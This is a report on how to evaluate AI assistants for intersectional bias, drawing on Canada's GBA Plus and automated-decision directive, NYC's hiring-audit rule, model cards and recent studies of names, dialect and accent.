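Canada extended GBA Plus to software through the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. The directive covers systems that make or support an administrative decision about a client, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Amendments in 2023 required bias testing of a system's model as well as its data, and made GBA Plus mandatory for systems at all but the lowest of four impact levels.

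The government has since amended the directive again. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a consultancy's guide, gives June 24, 2026 as the compliance deadline for existing systems. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), departments must test the data and the model for accuracy and bias before a system goes into use, whatever its impact level.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the latest amendments, states that a GBA Plus for an automated decision system should assess how the system, its data and the final decision might affect different population groups, and describe what the department will do about the risks. The draft recommends, but does not require, data broken down by gender and by intersecting factors such as age, disability and race. If the data do not exist, the department has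 to identify the gaps. This requirement is close to the duty to explain omissions that the 2019–20 reporting guidance lacked.

A department finds its system's impact level by filling in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it. One topic is how the system performs for clients with a range of intersecting identities. Officials complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system is used, which addresses the problem of late analysis. If the answers about risk reduction earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. A final score of up to 25% of the maximum puts a system at Level I.

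Officials who do not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This works against the purpose of the tool, because on the questions about risk, not knowing the answer makes a system look safer. For example, a system that would score 46 points out of 169, or 27%, if officials knew all the answers belongs at Level II and needs a GBA Plus. If they cannot answer questions that account for 4 of those points, the score falls to 42, or 25%, and the system drops to Level I, where the GBA Plus is no longer mandatory. Scoring an unknown answer as the highest risk would give officials a reason to find the answers.

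Departments must publish the final assessment on a government website, in English and French. It gives the impact level, the reasons for the rating and what officials wrote about the project, the decision, the data and the people they consulted. At Level II and above, departments also publish an expert review or a plain-language summary of it. Neither the 2023 directive nor the 2024 draft requires departments to publish error rates for each group, so an outsider can see that a department has a process for testing for bias but may not see the results.

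The directive lets senior officials stop a system. Under both versions, a Level III system needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board. Neither version states how large a difference between groups is too large, so whoever approves the system has to judge.

Most conversations between the public and an assistant would fall outside these rules. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* places a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers within the directive's scope, but not one that directs clients to government websites. If the second chatbot gave worse directions to people with limited English, they might never apply for a benefit, and there would be no administrative decision to examine. Much of the research on assistants is designed to measure this kind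 of quality-of-service harm.

International agreements on AI require less than Canada does. *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025) reviewed the main ones and found that they paid limited attention to intersectionality and lacked strong enforcement. The OECD's recommendation on AI mentions gender once, and the two documents the G7 adopted in 2023 do not mention it. UNESCO's recommendation has detailed policies on gender but is not binding.

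### Where the comparison breaks down

A model is much easier to test than a population because an evaluator can repeat a request under as many identities as needed, while a government cannot rerun a benefit programme on the same people with different identities. Canada had no indicator with data on disability, and filling that gap could take years of surveys. An evaluator could write test requests that present the user as disabled in an afternoon. A company testing a model therefore has much less excuse for missing data than a department running a programme.

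Privacy is also less of an obstacle with invented users. But evaluators can only use them to test how the assistant responds to the identities and requests they thought of. A government programme, by contrast, has real clients, whose outcomes officials can follow if they plan to. To learn what real people ask an assistant, how they phrase it and what happens to them after a bad answer, evaluators still need volunteers or real conversations, and Flack's objections apply to both.

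Models also change much faster than government programmes. The audit covered events up to January 2022, Parliament's committee held its hearing in November 2023, and its report appeared in February 2026. A developer may replace a model several times in four years, and each new version can treat groups differently. An evaluation of an assistant therefore has to be cheap enough to repeat with every update. Canada's directive partly addresses this by requiring departments to review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change.

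The two kinds of analysis also differ in what they count as a good result. People who use mainstreaming often recommend treating groups differently, as the witnesses did when they asked for in-person services in rural communities. A test of an assistant looks for differences in the answers that users get, and some of those differences are appropriate. A user who left school at fifteen may want a plainer explanation of a rental contract than a lawyer would, but both should learn that the landlord cannot keep the deposit without a reason. The evaluator therefore has to decide beforehand which parts of an answer must stay the same.

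## Choosing which groups to compare

After deciding which parts of an answer must stay the same, an evaluator chooses whose answers to compare. Canada's GBA Plus makes part of this choice in advance by starting every analysis from gender. In *The Lexicon of Mainstreaming Equality*, Hankivsky (2012) compares three methods and argues that starting from gender leads officials to overlook people.

Gender-based analysis examines how a policy affects women and men. Gender and diversity analysis starts there too, then examines differences among women and among men, for example by age, ethnicity or disability. In intersectionality-based analysis, the analyst assumes that several attributes may matter together and works out which ones from the case at hand, with no fixed starting point.

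Applied to an assistant, the first method would compare the answers women and men get. The second might add a comparison of older and younger women. If gender turned out to make little difference, only the third would let an evaluator leave it out of the main table and report language and schooling instead.

Hankivsky calls the second method "additive", meaning that analysts start from gender and add other attributes to it. This sense of the word is unrelated to the additive prediction in statistics. An evaluator could calculate every interaction correctly and still use Hankivsky's additive method by building every table around gender.

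Hankivsky has five objections to this approach. The attached attributes get less attention than gender, so a document may mention disabled women and then go back to discussing women in general. Analysts treat each attached group as uniform, as if there were only one way to be disabled, and let its most powerful members define it. They assume that a method built for gender will also work for other inequalities. They treat the groups as separate, for instance by listing women, men and vulnerable populations as three sets of beneficiaries. Finally, the approach can make disadvantaged groups compete for money and political support.

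The objection to treating groups as uniform applies to tests of assistants. "Non-native speakers" could include both a Danish engineer who has worked in English for twenty years and a refugee who began learning it last spring, and an average for the two describes neither. The objection to treating groups as separate also applies. According to the Scottish Government's *Using intersectionality to understand structural inequality in Scotland*, a 2018 plan against child poverty named six kinds of "priority families". Researchers at the think tank IPPR Scotland recommended studying the overlaps between them and other characteristics, since a family can belong to several at once.

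Extending a gender test to cover other groups is also risky, because evaluators often signal gender by changing the user's first name, and a name is a poor way to signal schooling or disability. The objection about competition is weaker here because adding a group to an automated test takes little work, although the engineers who fix the problems still have limited time.

The political scientist Pauline Rankin told a parliamentary committee that analysing every kind of difference through a single lens could lose "a lot of the precision of policy". Hankivsky replies that gender stays in the analysis but no longer automatically comes first. That addresses the fear that gender will disappear, but not the point about precision, since each extra attribute leaves fewer people in each group. The practical answer is to report both levels, as Barocas and colleagues recommend, so that readers can see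 the average for women as well as the rates for particular groups of women.

### A framework of twelve questions

Hankivsky, Grace and colleagues (2014), in *An intersectionality-based policy analysis framework*, turned the third method into principles and questions for health policy. Officials had told them of "lens fatigue" from having to apply separate checklists for gender, age and geography.

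NCCDH, a Canadian public health centre, lists eight principles in its guide to the paper, *An intersectionality-based policy analysis framework*. Two of them, equity and social justice, are goals. Under the other six, analysts should look at how categories intersect, consider power as well as time and place, link individual lives to wider structures, examine their own position and assumptions (reflexivity), and treat the experience of the people affected as evidence alongside statistics (diverse knowledges).

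The first five questions are descriptive. They ask:

1. what knowledge, values and experience the analyst brings;
2. what the policy "problem" is;
3. how people came to see it that way;
4. how this view of the problem affects different groups;
5. what current policies do about it.

The other seven are "transformative", meaning that they look for changes that would reduce inequity. They ask:

6. which inequities actually exist;
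7. where and how to intervene;
8. which solutions are feasible in the short, medium and long term;
9. how the proposals will reduce inequities;
10. how to make sure that people carry them out;
11. how anyone will know whether inequities have fallen;
12. how the exercise has changed the analysts' own thinking.

Of the paper's seven case studies, the one on end-of-life care in British Columbia shows most clearly how the fourth question can change an analysis. The province wanted to help more people die at home instead of in hospital. Research on caring for the dying often treats it as a women's issue, so a gender-based analysis would probably have started with the burden on wives and daughters. Melissa Giesbrecht, who co-wrote the paper, instead asked which groups gained and which lost when the government defined the problem as too few deaths at home.

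The policy suited people who owned a home near a town, had a predictable illness and knew someone healthy and available to look after them, typically an educated woman. It worked much less well for people in remote areas or insecure housing. Giesbrecht concluded that location, housing and social networks might affect caregivers' experiences more than being a woman did. The analysis also found that more hospices would benefit several groups that a list of identities would separate: Haida people who prefer, for spiritual reasons, that a death not happen in the home, people without secure housing, and people with no family caregiver.

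This example shows what the questions can do, but it doesn't test whether they work better than another method. Hankivsky and colleagues wrote the case studies for their own framework, and nobody gave the same policy to a second analyst with a different checklist. Hankivsky and colleagues acknowledge that users choose which questions to answer, so they may miss something, and that the necessary data often do not exist.

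Still, Giesbrecht's way of finding the groups is useful to evaluators. The policy required people to have a home and someone in it to provide care, and the important attributes came from those requirements. Users of an assistant likewise have to put their problem into writing, supply the relevant facts and notice when an answer is wrong. People who have trouble with any of these are good candidates for a comparison, even if they aren't on a standard list of identities.

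### Three ways to handle categories

Comparing groups assumes that the groups are reasonable ones. In *The Complexity of Intersectionality* (2005), the sociologist Leslie McCall described three approaches researchers take to this assumption. Anticategorical researchers question the categories because they think categories oversimplify people's lives. Intracategorical researchers study one neglected group in depth. Intercategorical researchers provisionally accept the existing categories so they can measure inequality between groups.

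Disaggregated evaluation is intercategorical, but the other two approaches can improve it. An anticategorical critic might ask whether "native speaker" is a sensible label in Nigeria or India, where many people grow up using English alongside other languages. The evaluator could then drop the label and group people by how well they write English.

*Exploring the promises of intersectionality for advancing women's health research*, by Hankivsky, Reid and colleagues, describes a study that resembles intracategorical work. Colleen Varcoe and Sheila Dick interviewed 30 rural women in British Columbia who had experienced partner violence and thought they might have been at risk of HIV. Poverty, gender and geography affected Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal women alike, but colonisation and racism affected them differently. Dick, who belonged to the local First Nation, noticed that Varcoe was assuming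 the women had once lived a "normal" life without violence. An evaluator who read conversations with a few dozen users from one group might find problems that the table has no column for.

Barocas and colleagues raise a related choice between social constructs, such as race, and observable properties, such as skin tone. For an assistant, "non-native speaker" is a social category, while missing articles and unusual word order are properties of the message. Observable properties are easier to define, and evaluators don't have to guess who somebody is. But a native speaker typing in a hurry also drops articles, so a gap in results between tidy and untidy messages does not show which people are worse off. Social categories are harder to assign, and people may object to the labels, but they often correspond to who is disadvantaged. One solution is to test the observable feature and then find out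 how common it is in each social group.

### Choosing groups for a benefits assistant

Suppose a charity plans to launch an assistant for people who have applied for a disability benefit. Applicants who are refused have one month to challenge the decision.

**The charity starts from the harm and the setting.** The worst likely harm is that a claimant with a good case misses the deadline, so the charity requires every answer about a refusal to include the deadline, how to challenge the decision and where to get free help. The tone and length may vary.

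The charity also has to decide what the evaluation is for. Barocas and colleagues distinguish tests that show whether a gap exists from tests that look for its cause. They also distinguish tests about particular people in the past from tests about whoever may use the system later. The charity has no users yet, so it starts by using written requests to test whether a gap is likely to exist.

The charity lists who could be affected. Users need to write in English, describe a decision letter accurately and spot mistakes, which may be harder for people who are still learning English, have little schooling or have a condition that affects their memory. The charity then shows the list to claimants and experienced advisers, who point out that relatives and support workers often write on a claimant's behalf. Nobody on the technical team had considered this.

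**Choose the attributes.** For each one, the charity writes down a reason and a decision:

| Attribute | Why it might matter here | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Written English | The assistant may simplify its answer and drop the deadline | Cross with the other main attributes |
| Schooling | The assistant may leave out the legal steps | Cross |
| Type of condition | Memory problems make a message harder to follow | Cross |
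| Who is writing | The assistant may advise the helper and forget the claimant's deadline | Report separately |
| Gender | No specific reason in this setting | Report separately; cross if a gap appears |
| Immigration status | The rules on entitlement may differ, so the correct answer changes | Test with its own list of required points |

Some evidence supports the first two rows, because Poole-Dayan and co-authors found the largest drops in accuracy for less educated non-native speakers. The third row compares users whose condition affects how they write and read with users whose condition does not. Comparing disabled with non-disabled users would be useless here, because everybody who applies for this benefit has a disability or a health condition.

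Immigration status needs separate treatment because the correct answer may depend on it. If the charity only compared the answers, it would count accurate advice as bias.

How finely to split users depends partly on how many answers the charity can check. Crossing three attributes with two values each gives 8 subgroups, while crossing all six would give 64. Suppose the charity writes 40 questions and sends each one five times for every subgroup. That produces 200 answers per subgroup, or 1,600 for 8 subgroups and 12,800 for 64. If a trained adviser takes three minutes to check each answer, checking takes 80 hours for 8 subgroups and 640 hours for 64.

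Cost limits how finely the charity can split groups, and a further split is useful only if it could change what the charity does. Separating people with memory problems from people with concentration problems would be worthwhile if one group needed a written reminder and the other needed shorter steps. If both groups would get the same fix, the split would only make the results noisier.

Intersectional theory and statistics are in tension over when to choose the groups. The primer *Intersectionality 101* holds that analysts must discover the categories and their importance during the investigation. But an evaluator who picks groups after seeing the results will sometimes pick one whose gap arose by chance. Separating exploratory from confirmatory evaluations, as Barocas and colleagues do, lets an evaluator discover groups and still guard against chance findings. The charity can first run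 a broad, automatically scored test covering all six attributes to look for unexpected gaps. It can then choose a few subgroups, write down what it expects to find, and test them again with new questions and human checkers. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory, because a confirmatory one has to account for everything else that could affect the result.

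In the charity's case, that includes how clearly the user explains the problem. If all the test messages are complete and well organised, the assistant may do equally well for everybody, and the test will miss any gap that appears only when messages are muddled. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar problem in face detection, where poor lighting reduces accuracy more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light misses the difference. The charity should write clear and muddled versions of each question for every subgroup.

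An evaluation should record which groups it left out. The charity left out people who write in languages other than English, because the assistant works only in English. It also left out people whose first language is a sign language, because nobody on the team could write realistic messages for them. People who cannot get online are missing too, which is also a reason for the charity to keep a telephone line. The charity publishes these gaps with the results.

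### What model cards ask for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gave developers a template for publishing such results. It proposed that every released model come with a model card, a document of one or two pages that states what the model is for and how well it performs. The card gives results for each factor alone and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible.

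Two of the prompts help readers see which groups were left out. For the first, the developer lists the factors that could foreseeably affect performance and the factors the card reports, and explains any difference between the lists. For the second, in a final section, the developer states whether the test data lacked any relevant group.

One of the proposal's two sample cards is for a system that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The people in the photographs are again not its users, but the results show why it matters to combine age and gender. The system tended to miss real smiles in men as a whole. When it reported a smile, it was much more likely to be wrong for older men than for other groups. A developer who looked only at the first result might make the system report smiles more readily, which could make the second problem worse. According to the card, the data did not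 include race or skin type.

The other sample card compares two versions of a system that scores how toxic a comment is. The first version did poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later version did much better. The developers tested both on the same artificial sentences, so readers could see the improvement for each term.

People can still fill in a template badly. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a model card's value depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they also recommend outside audits. Canada had the same problem with mandatory GBA Plus. Model cards were also designed with narrower systems in mind. A smile detector has a short list of foreseeable factors, but a general assistant may give benefits advice in one conversation and help with physics in the next, and the relevant groups differ between the two.

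### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires results for combinations of groups when employers use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The law concerns the people a system judges, so it does not apply to how an assistant treats its users, but it is an example of a regulator having to specify exactly which groups to compare.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires an independent bias audit no more than a year before an employer uses an automated employment decision tool. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest share for any group to get an "impact ratio". The auditor must do this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. Employers must publish the results on their websites.

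The rule includes a made-up example with 2,571 applicants. These are five of its fourteen combined groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian men | 321 | 52.0% | 0.997 |
| Asian women | 295 | 45.8% | 0.877 |
| Black men | 226 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The combined ratio for Asian women is 0.877. This gap doesn't show in the separate ratios, which look reassuring at 0.979 for women and 0.95 for Asian applicants.

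The example also contains a mistake that crossing helps expose. In the table for race and ethnicity, the tool selects 50% of Hispanic applicants. In the combined table, it selects 43.9% of Hispanic men and 43.2% of Hispanic women, and no average of those rates can equal 50%. The combined figures imply a ratio of about 0.84 for Hispanic applicants, not the 0.97 given in the rule. Anyone who publishes both kinds of table should check that the cells add up to the totals.

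Auditors may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the example, this applies to three of the fourteen combined groups, including the one with the lowest ratio. The exemption is reasonable because a single selection can change a small group's ratio a lot. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.789 to 0.90. The employer must still publish the auditor's reason for leaving a group out, along with the group's size and selection rate, from which readers can work out the ratio.

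But the threshold should be a minimum number of people rather than a percentage. The rule's second example has 168 applicants, so 2% is just over three people, and the auditor has to report ratios for groups as small as four. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000, even though that is more than enough people for a reliable estimate. A later section explains how to estimate results for groups below the minimum.

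A more serious limit is that the rule leaves out age and disability. Its categories come from a form that employers already file with the federal government, which makes the rule practical. The rule does require a count of people whose sex or race is unknown, 250 in the first example, so readers can see how much of that data is missing.

Combining data from different settings can also hide gaps. For example, if an audit pools data from several employers, the overall result may not show a gap in one kind of job. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

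Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 called it "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. Weak enforcement is little evidence about whether the combined tables are useful, since they can help only if employers produce them.

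### Objections to subgroup tables

Some scholars think subgroup tables miss the point of intersectionality. In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), the philosopher Youjin Kong argued that researchers who seek equal results across subgroups focus on combinations of attributes, such as race and gender, and neglect combinations of oppression, such as racism and sexism.

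*Intersectional Promises* (Kochkina, 2025) makes a similar criticism of Canada's 2022 action plan against gender-based violence, using four questions adapted from Hankivsky's 2012 version of the framework. The plan uses the words "intersectional" and "intersectionality" 21 times, but it defines the idea by each person's identity categories. Kochkina thinks this obscures how institutions and existing policies help produce inequality.

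The criticism is fair about what such an evaluation can explain. The charity's table might show that its assistant omits the deadline more often for people with little schooling, but it could not show why claimants have only a month, or whether a public office has closed its advice desk because the assistant exists. Equal results across subgroups do not prove that a service is just, because the charity could close every gap in the table and still leave all its users worse off than when they could talk to a person.

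However, the critics also need crossed data. Kochkina herself objects that the action plan measures progress with data that are not intersectional, and answering the eleventh question in the 2014 framework requires some measure of inequity. Crenshaw's criticism of the General Motors ruling also depended on looking at Black women's jobs separately. A table can show that a group is losing out, and interviews and history can then help explain why.

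Kochkina also cites scholars who warn against studying marginalised people only by comparing them with an imagined norm. New York's ratio makes such a comparison, because the most-selected group becomes the standard for everyone else. If a tool treated every group badly, all the ratios could still be close to 1. The charity avoids this by checking each answer against a fixed list of required points. It can report that 70% of answers to one subgroup included the deadline, which is too low whatever the other subgroups got.

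Another objection is that splitting groups has no natural end. Older women with little schooling differ by region, and those in one region differ by health. Kong describes a dilemma in which evaluators either keep dividing groups or stop at an arbitrary point and risk hiding unfairness inside the groups they chose. In their paper on women's health, Hankivsky, Reid and co-authors concede that researchers had done little to establish whether every intersection always matters, or when some matter most.

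No formula removes this problem, but the purpose of the evaluation limits it. The charity wants to prevent missed deadlines, so it can stop splitting groups when a further split would not change the assistant or the help people get. If it stops too early, a broad exploratory test can catch some of the groups it missed, and user complaints after launch can catch more. Two careful evaluators could still choose different groups for the same assistant. If both publish their lists and reasons, a claimants' organisation can see which groups neither tested and ask for them to be included next time.

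## How a user's identity enters a test

An assistant can treat two groups of users differently only if its input differs between them. The difference might be in a user's self-description, first name, grammar, accent or record of earlier chats. After choosing the groups, the evaluator must choose which of these signals to use, and different signals for the same group can lead to opposite conclusions.

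### From a pair to a set of four

Most tests use counterfactual pairs, which are requests that differ only in the identity the user signals. For example, an evaluator might use them to test whether an assistant gives non-native speakers worse advice about rental deposits.

1. The evaluator writes a question with the same correct answer for everybody, such as whether a landlord can keep a deposit because the tenant painted a wall.
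2. One copy of the question begins "I learned English as an adult" and the other begins "I grew up speaking English".
3. The evaluator sends each copy many times, always in a new chat.
4. Someone who cannot see the opening sentence scores every answer, for example by checking whether it explains how to dispute the deduction.
5. The evaluator subtracts one copy's average score from the other's, then repeats the procedure with many other questions.

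Both copies need an identity signal, because if one said nothing about the user, the comparison would mix the effect of the group with the effect of mentioning any personal detail. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge posts from a forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. Adding an identity signal for any group lowered the models' agreement with the forum's verdicts by up to 7 percentage points.

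To cross two attributes, the evaluator writes four openings:

| | More schooling | Less schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | "I grew up speaking English and went to university." | "I grew up speaking English and left school at fifteen." |
| Non-native speaker | "I learned English as an adult and went to university." | "I learned English as an adult and left school at fifteen." |

This set contains four pairs. Each column shows the effect of language at one level of schooling, and each row shows the effect of schooling for one language group. The interaction is the difference between the two language gaps, as in the refusal example at the start of this report.

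A message with two personal details is longer than a message with one, so an evaluator who also wants to test one attribute alone has to keep the messages comparable. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) solves this with invented dialogues that hint at a user's race, gender or age through details such as food and hobbies. A dialogue that hints at two attributes contains two hints for each. To test one attribute alone, the researchers replaced the other attribute's hints with neutral remarks. They also shuffled the order of the hints.

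### What each signal carries

| Signal | What stays the same | What else may change | Resemblance to real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity or biography | The request | The user seems to think the detail matters | Low, unless the detail is relevant to the request |
| First name | The request | Hints of class, age and religion | Good if the assistant stores names |
| Dialect or writing style | The intended meaning | Formality, region, ease of reading | Good if native writers produce the text |
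| Voice | The words | The individual speaker, sound quality | Good for spoken assistants |
| Stored memory | The request | Anything else in the memory, such as a job or an illness | Good if the memories are realistic |
| The user's own earlier conversation | Only the final question | Topic, length, mood, the assistant's earlier replies | Closest |

Identities are easiest to control and combine when the prompt states them, as the biographies in Poole-Dayan and co-authors' experiment do. But few people would open a request with "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", as the prompts in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) do. A model may also treat such a sentence as an instruction to tailor the answer. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), a study of programming help, 65% of answers contained a greeting that the researchers counted as a sign of the user's identity, and 32.5%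 contained text in the user's native language. How realistic a stated identity is depends on the product. Someone asking about a disability benefit, for example, has a good reason to mention a disability.

Names are a more natural cue than an explicit statement of identity, but a much weaker one. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked models to guess users' race. When the prompt said that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 guessed correctly 99% of the time. When the prompt contained only a first name strongly associated with Black Americans, it guessed "Black" between 9% and 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. These guesses are only indirect evidence of what affects a model's advice, but if a test using names finds no racial gap, the reason may be that the names barely signaled race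 to the model.

Signaling a user's identity through dialect changes the wording of the request. Tonneau and colleagues had a model rewrite requests in African American Vernacular English, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss", and a native speaker checked the results. *Dialect vs Demographics* made smaller edits, such as adding the particle "lah" for Singaporean English, to keep each request's keywords and intent. Smaller edits make it easier to attribute differences in the responses to dialect, but the paper acknowledges that the edited text may not reflect how native speakers write.

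A user's dialect can change a model's advice even when the model does not identify the user's group. OLMo-2, a small open model, never identified the writer of a dialect message as Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. Asking a model to identify its users is therefore a poor way to test whether it treats them equally.

### OpenAI's study of names

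In the First-Person Fairness study, Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million English requests that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had sent by early January 2024, plus requests from two public collections. They had six OpenAI models answer these requests as if the user had a different name. They replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

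A model sorted the requests into 66 tasks, such as debugging code and writing a cover letter, in nine domains. These tasks covered about 30% of requests, so the researchers also tested a random sample of all chats. They used 30 common names to compare women with men. For race, they used 320 names, 40 for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White).

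GPT-4o graded the answers in pairs. For each request, it judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would have to go to the woman and which to the man. The researchers did not tell it who had received which answer, because in early trials that revealed this, it labelled nearly every difference harmful, even when they swapped the groups. They also showed it each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour one position.

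Answers vary by chance, so some pairs will look stereotyped even if the name has no effect. The study therefore subtracts the reverse cases:

net rate = P(pair fits the stereotype) − P(pair reverses it)

In the earlier "ece" example, about half of the answers to Ashley concerned early childhood education, compared with 5% of the answers to Anthony. In a random pair of answers, the chance that Ashley gets education and Anthony gets engineering is about 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. The chance of the reverse is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%, so the net rate for this request would be 45%. If both users got education half the time, each chance would be 25% and the net rate would be zero.

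In the random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest in open-ended writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when asked to write a story, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task. GPT-4o's ratings of the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers, including their accuracy and clarity, showed no statistically significant differences by gender or race.

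These rates depend on the grader, so the researchers compared its ratings with those of 454 people. For each comparison, about 40 people judged each of roughly 50 pairs of answers:

| Names compared | Correlation between grader and people | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women's and men's | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

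The grader is therefore fairly trustworthy on gender but not on Hispanic names. Even the gender figure may overstate agreement, because the researchers chose pairs from across the whole range of ratings, including the extremes. Most pairs in ordinary chats score close to zero, where agreement is harder.

Storing the name in ChatGPT's Memory, which saves facts from earlier chats, led to rates about twice as high as storing it in Custom Instructions, a profile that users write themselves. One possible reason is that the system introduced the profile with a note that it was "not relevant to 99% of requests".

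The study crossed race and gender only in part. When comparing races, it matched names by gender and then averaged the results for women and men, which could hide a problem specific to Black women. It also measured the gap between women's and men's names within each race, and found the most gender stereotyping among White names and the least among Asian names, but it did not test whether those gaps differed by more than chance. The grader checked only for gender stereotypes in general, so it could have missed stereotypes specific to Black women.

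Eloundou and colleagues removed requests that revealed the user's gender or race, which isolates the effect of the name. As a result, the study cannot show whether women or Black users get worse answers to the messages they actually write. They acknowledge that groups differ in writing style and topic, and that their method cannot detect biases that arise from these differences.

### A study of accent and gender

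Some newer models process speech directly instead of first converting it to text, so they also receive the speaker's accent and pitch. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, crossed six English accents with male and female voices. They cloned the recorded voices of one man and one woman for each accent and had all twelve voices ask the same 40 questions, with and without hesitations. Three speech models answered these 960 recordings, giving 2,880 answers. Gemini 3 Flash then rated the text of each answer from 1 to 5, with no information about the speaker.

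Helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly by accent alone. When the results were split by both accent and gender, women with Eastern European accents had the lowest average, 3.15, and women with southern British accents had the highest, 3.62. An average for all women would have combined the worst-served and best-served groups. The man scored 0.38 points higher than the woman among Eastern European voices, but the woman scored higher among southern British voices, so the gender gap differed by more than 0.38 points between the two accents.

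The difference was in the content of the advice. Direct comparisons of respectfulness ended in a tie 88% of the time. Low-rated answers were mostly generic and about half as long as high-rated ones. OmniVinci and LFM2-Audio produced all but four of the 879 low-rated answers. LFM2-Audio also made far more errors transcribing Eastern European speech than southern British speech, so some of its poor answers may have resulted from misunderstood questions. The other two models transcribed every accent about equally well.

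The study used only one voice per subgroup, so it cannot separate the effect of being an Eastern European woman from the effect of that particular woman's voice or a flaw in its cloned version, as Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger test would use perhaps ten speakers per subgroup and check whether the gap persists across them.

Eighteen human raters also compared written answers, and ranked those given to voices with Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly below those given to voices with US accents. This supports an accent gap, but the published human results do not separate men's and women's voices, so they do not confirm the interaction between accent and gender.

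### Why the methods disagree

Tonneau and colleagues compared names, dialect, earlier chats and stated identities as signals of who the user is, using the same questions about health, pay and law. They tested three models. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two signals showed racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An audit using a single signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the gap 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

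Invented personas can exaggerate differences between groups. Weeber and colleagues tested 24 combinations of task and attribute. They found significant differences in 20 when the user stated an identity, but in only one when a name appeared in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the chat. Real users' earlier chats produced significant differences in nine. That last result is uncertain because they used only five chats for each group and did not control what the chats were about.

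Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared invented user profiles with real users' accounts in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. They paid 800 people, divided equally between Black women, Black men, White women and White men, to put 13 set questions to ChatGPT or Gemini in their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, a model with no information about the user named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in people's own accounts. Invented profiles reproduced the variety of real answers better than a blank account did, but recommendations tended to vary even more than they did between real people.

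Name swaps can instead understate differences between groups. Names are weak signals of group membership, and in 2024 ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats. A small result may therefore accurately measure the effect of a stored name, but it is a poor estimate of the total difference between groups.

Real users from different groups also ask different questions. *The AI Gap* (2025) collected 6,482 prompts that people of different social classes said they had sent to chatbots. The prompts differed by class in length and concreteness, and upper-class participants more often used chatbots for technical tasks such as coding and data analysis. Some participants may have had a chatbot invent their examples. If the pattern is real, a test that gives every group the same questions misses some of the differences in their experiences.

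Studies with real users can include those differences, but they make it harder to tell what caused a gap. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used 34,532 chats by people who had reported their own demographics. They added an advice question to the end of each chat and compared three models' answers. Where groups differed significantly in the salary a model recommended, the largest gap between two groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Between individual chats, the recommendation could differ by as much as $20,000.

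The topic of the earlier chat, such as a job search or travel, predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. The differences between groups can still be harmful, because a group that more often discusses a topic that lowers the recommended salary will get lower recommendations. A name swap would miss this because it keeps the topic the same.

Researchers also steered most of these chats. In one of the two datasets, about 60% of the chats followed an instruction to discuss personal values or something controversial. In the other, three quarters opened with a line the researchers supplied. Both practices probably made the groups' topics more alike, so the gaps between groups could be larger in everyday use.

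None of these studies of real users establishes how assistants treat combinations of groups. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared groups on one attribute at a time. Wang and colleagues recruited participants from four crossed groups, but their main results compare real accounts with blank or simulated ones rather than comparing Black women with the other three groups.

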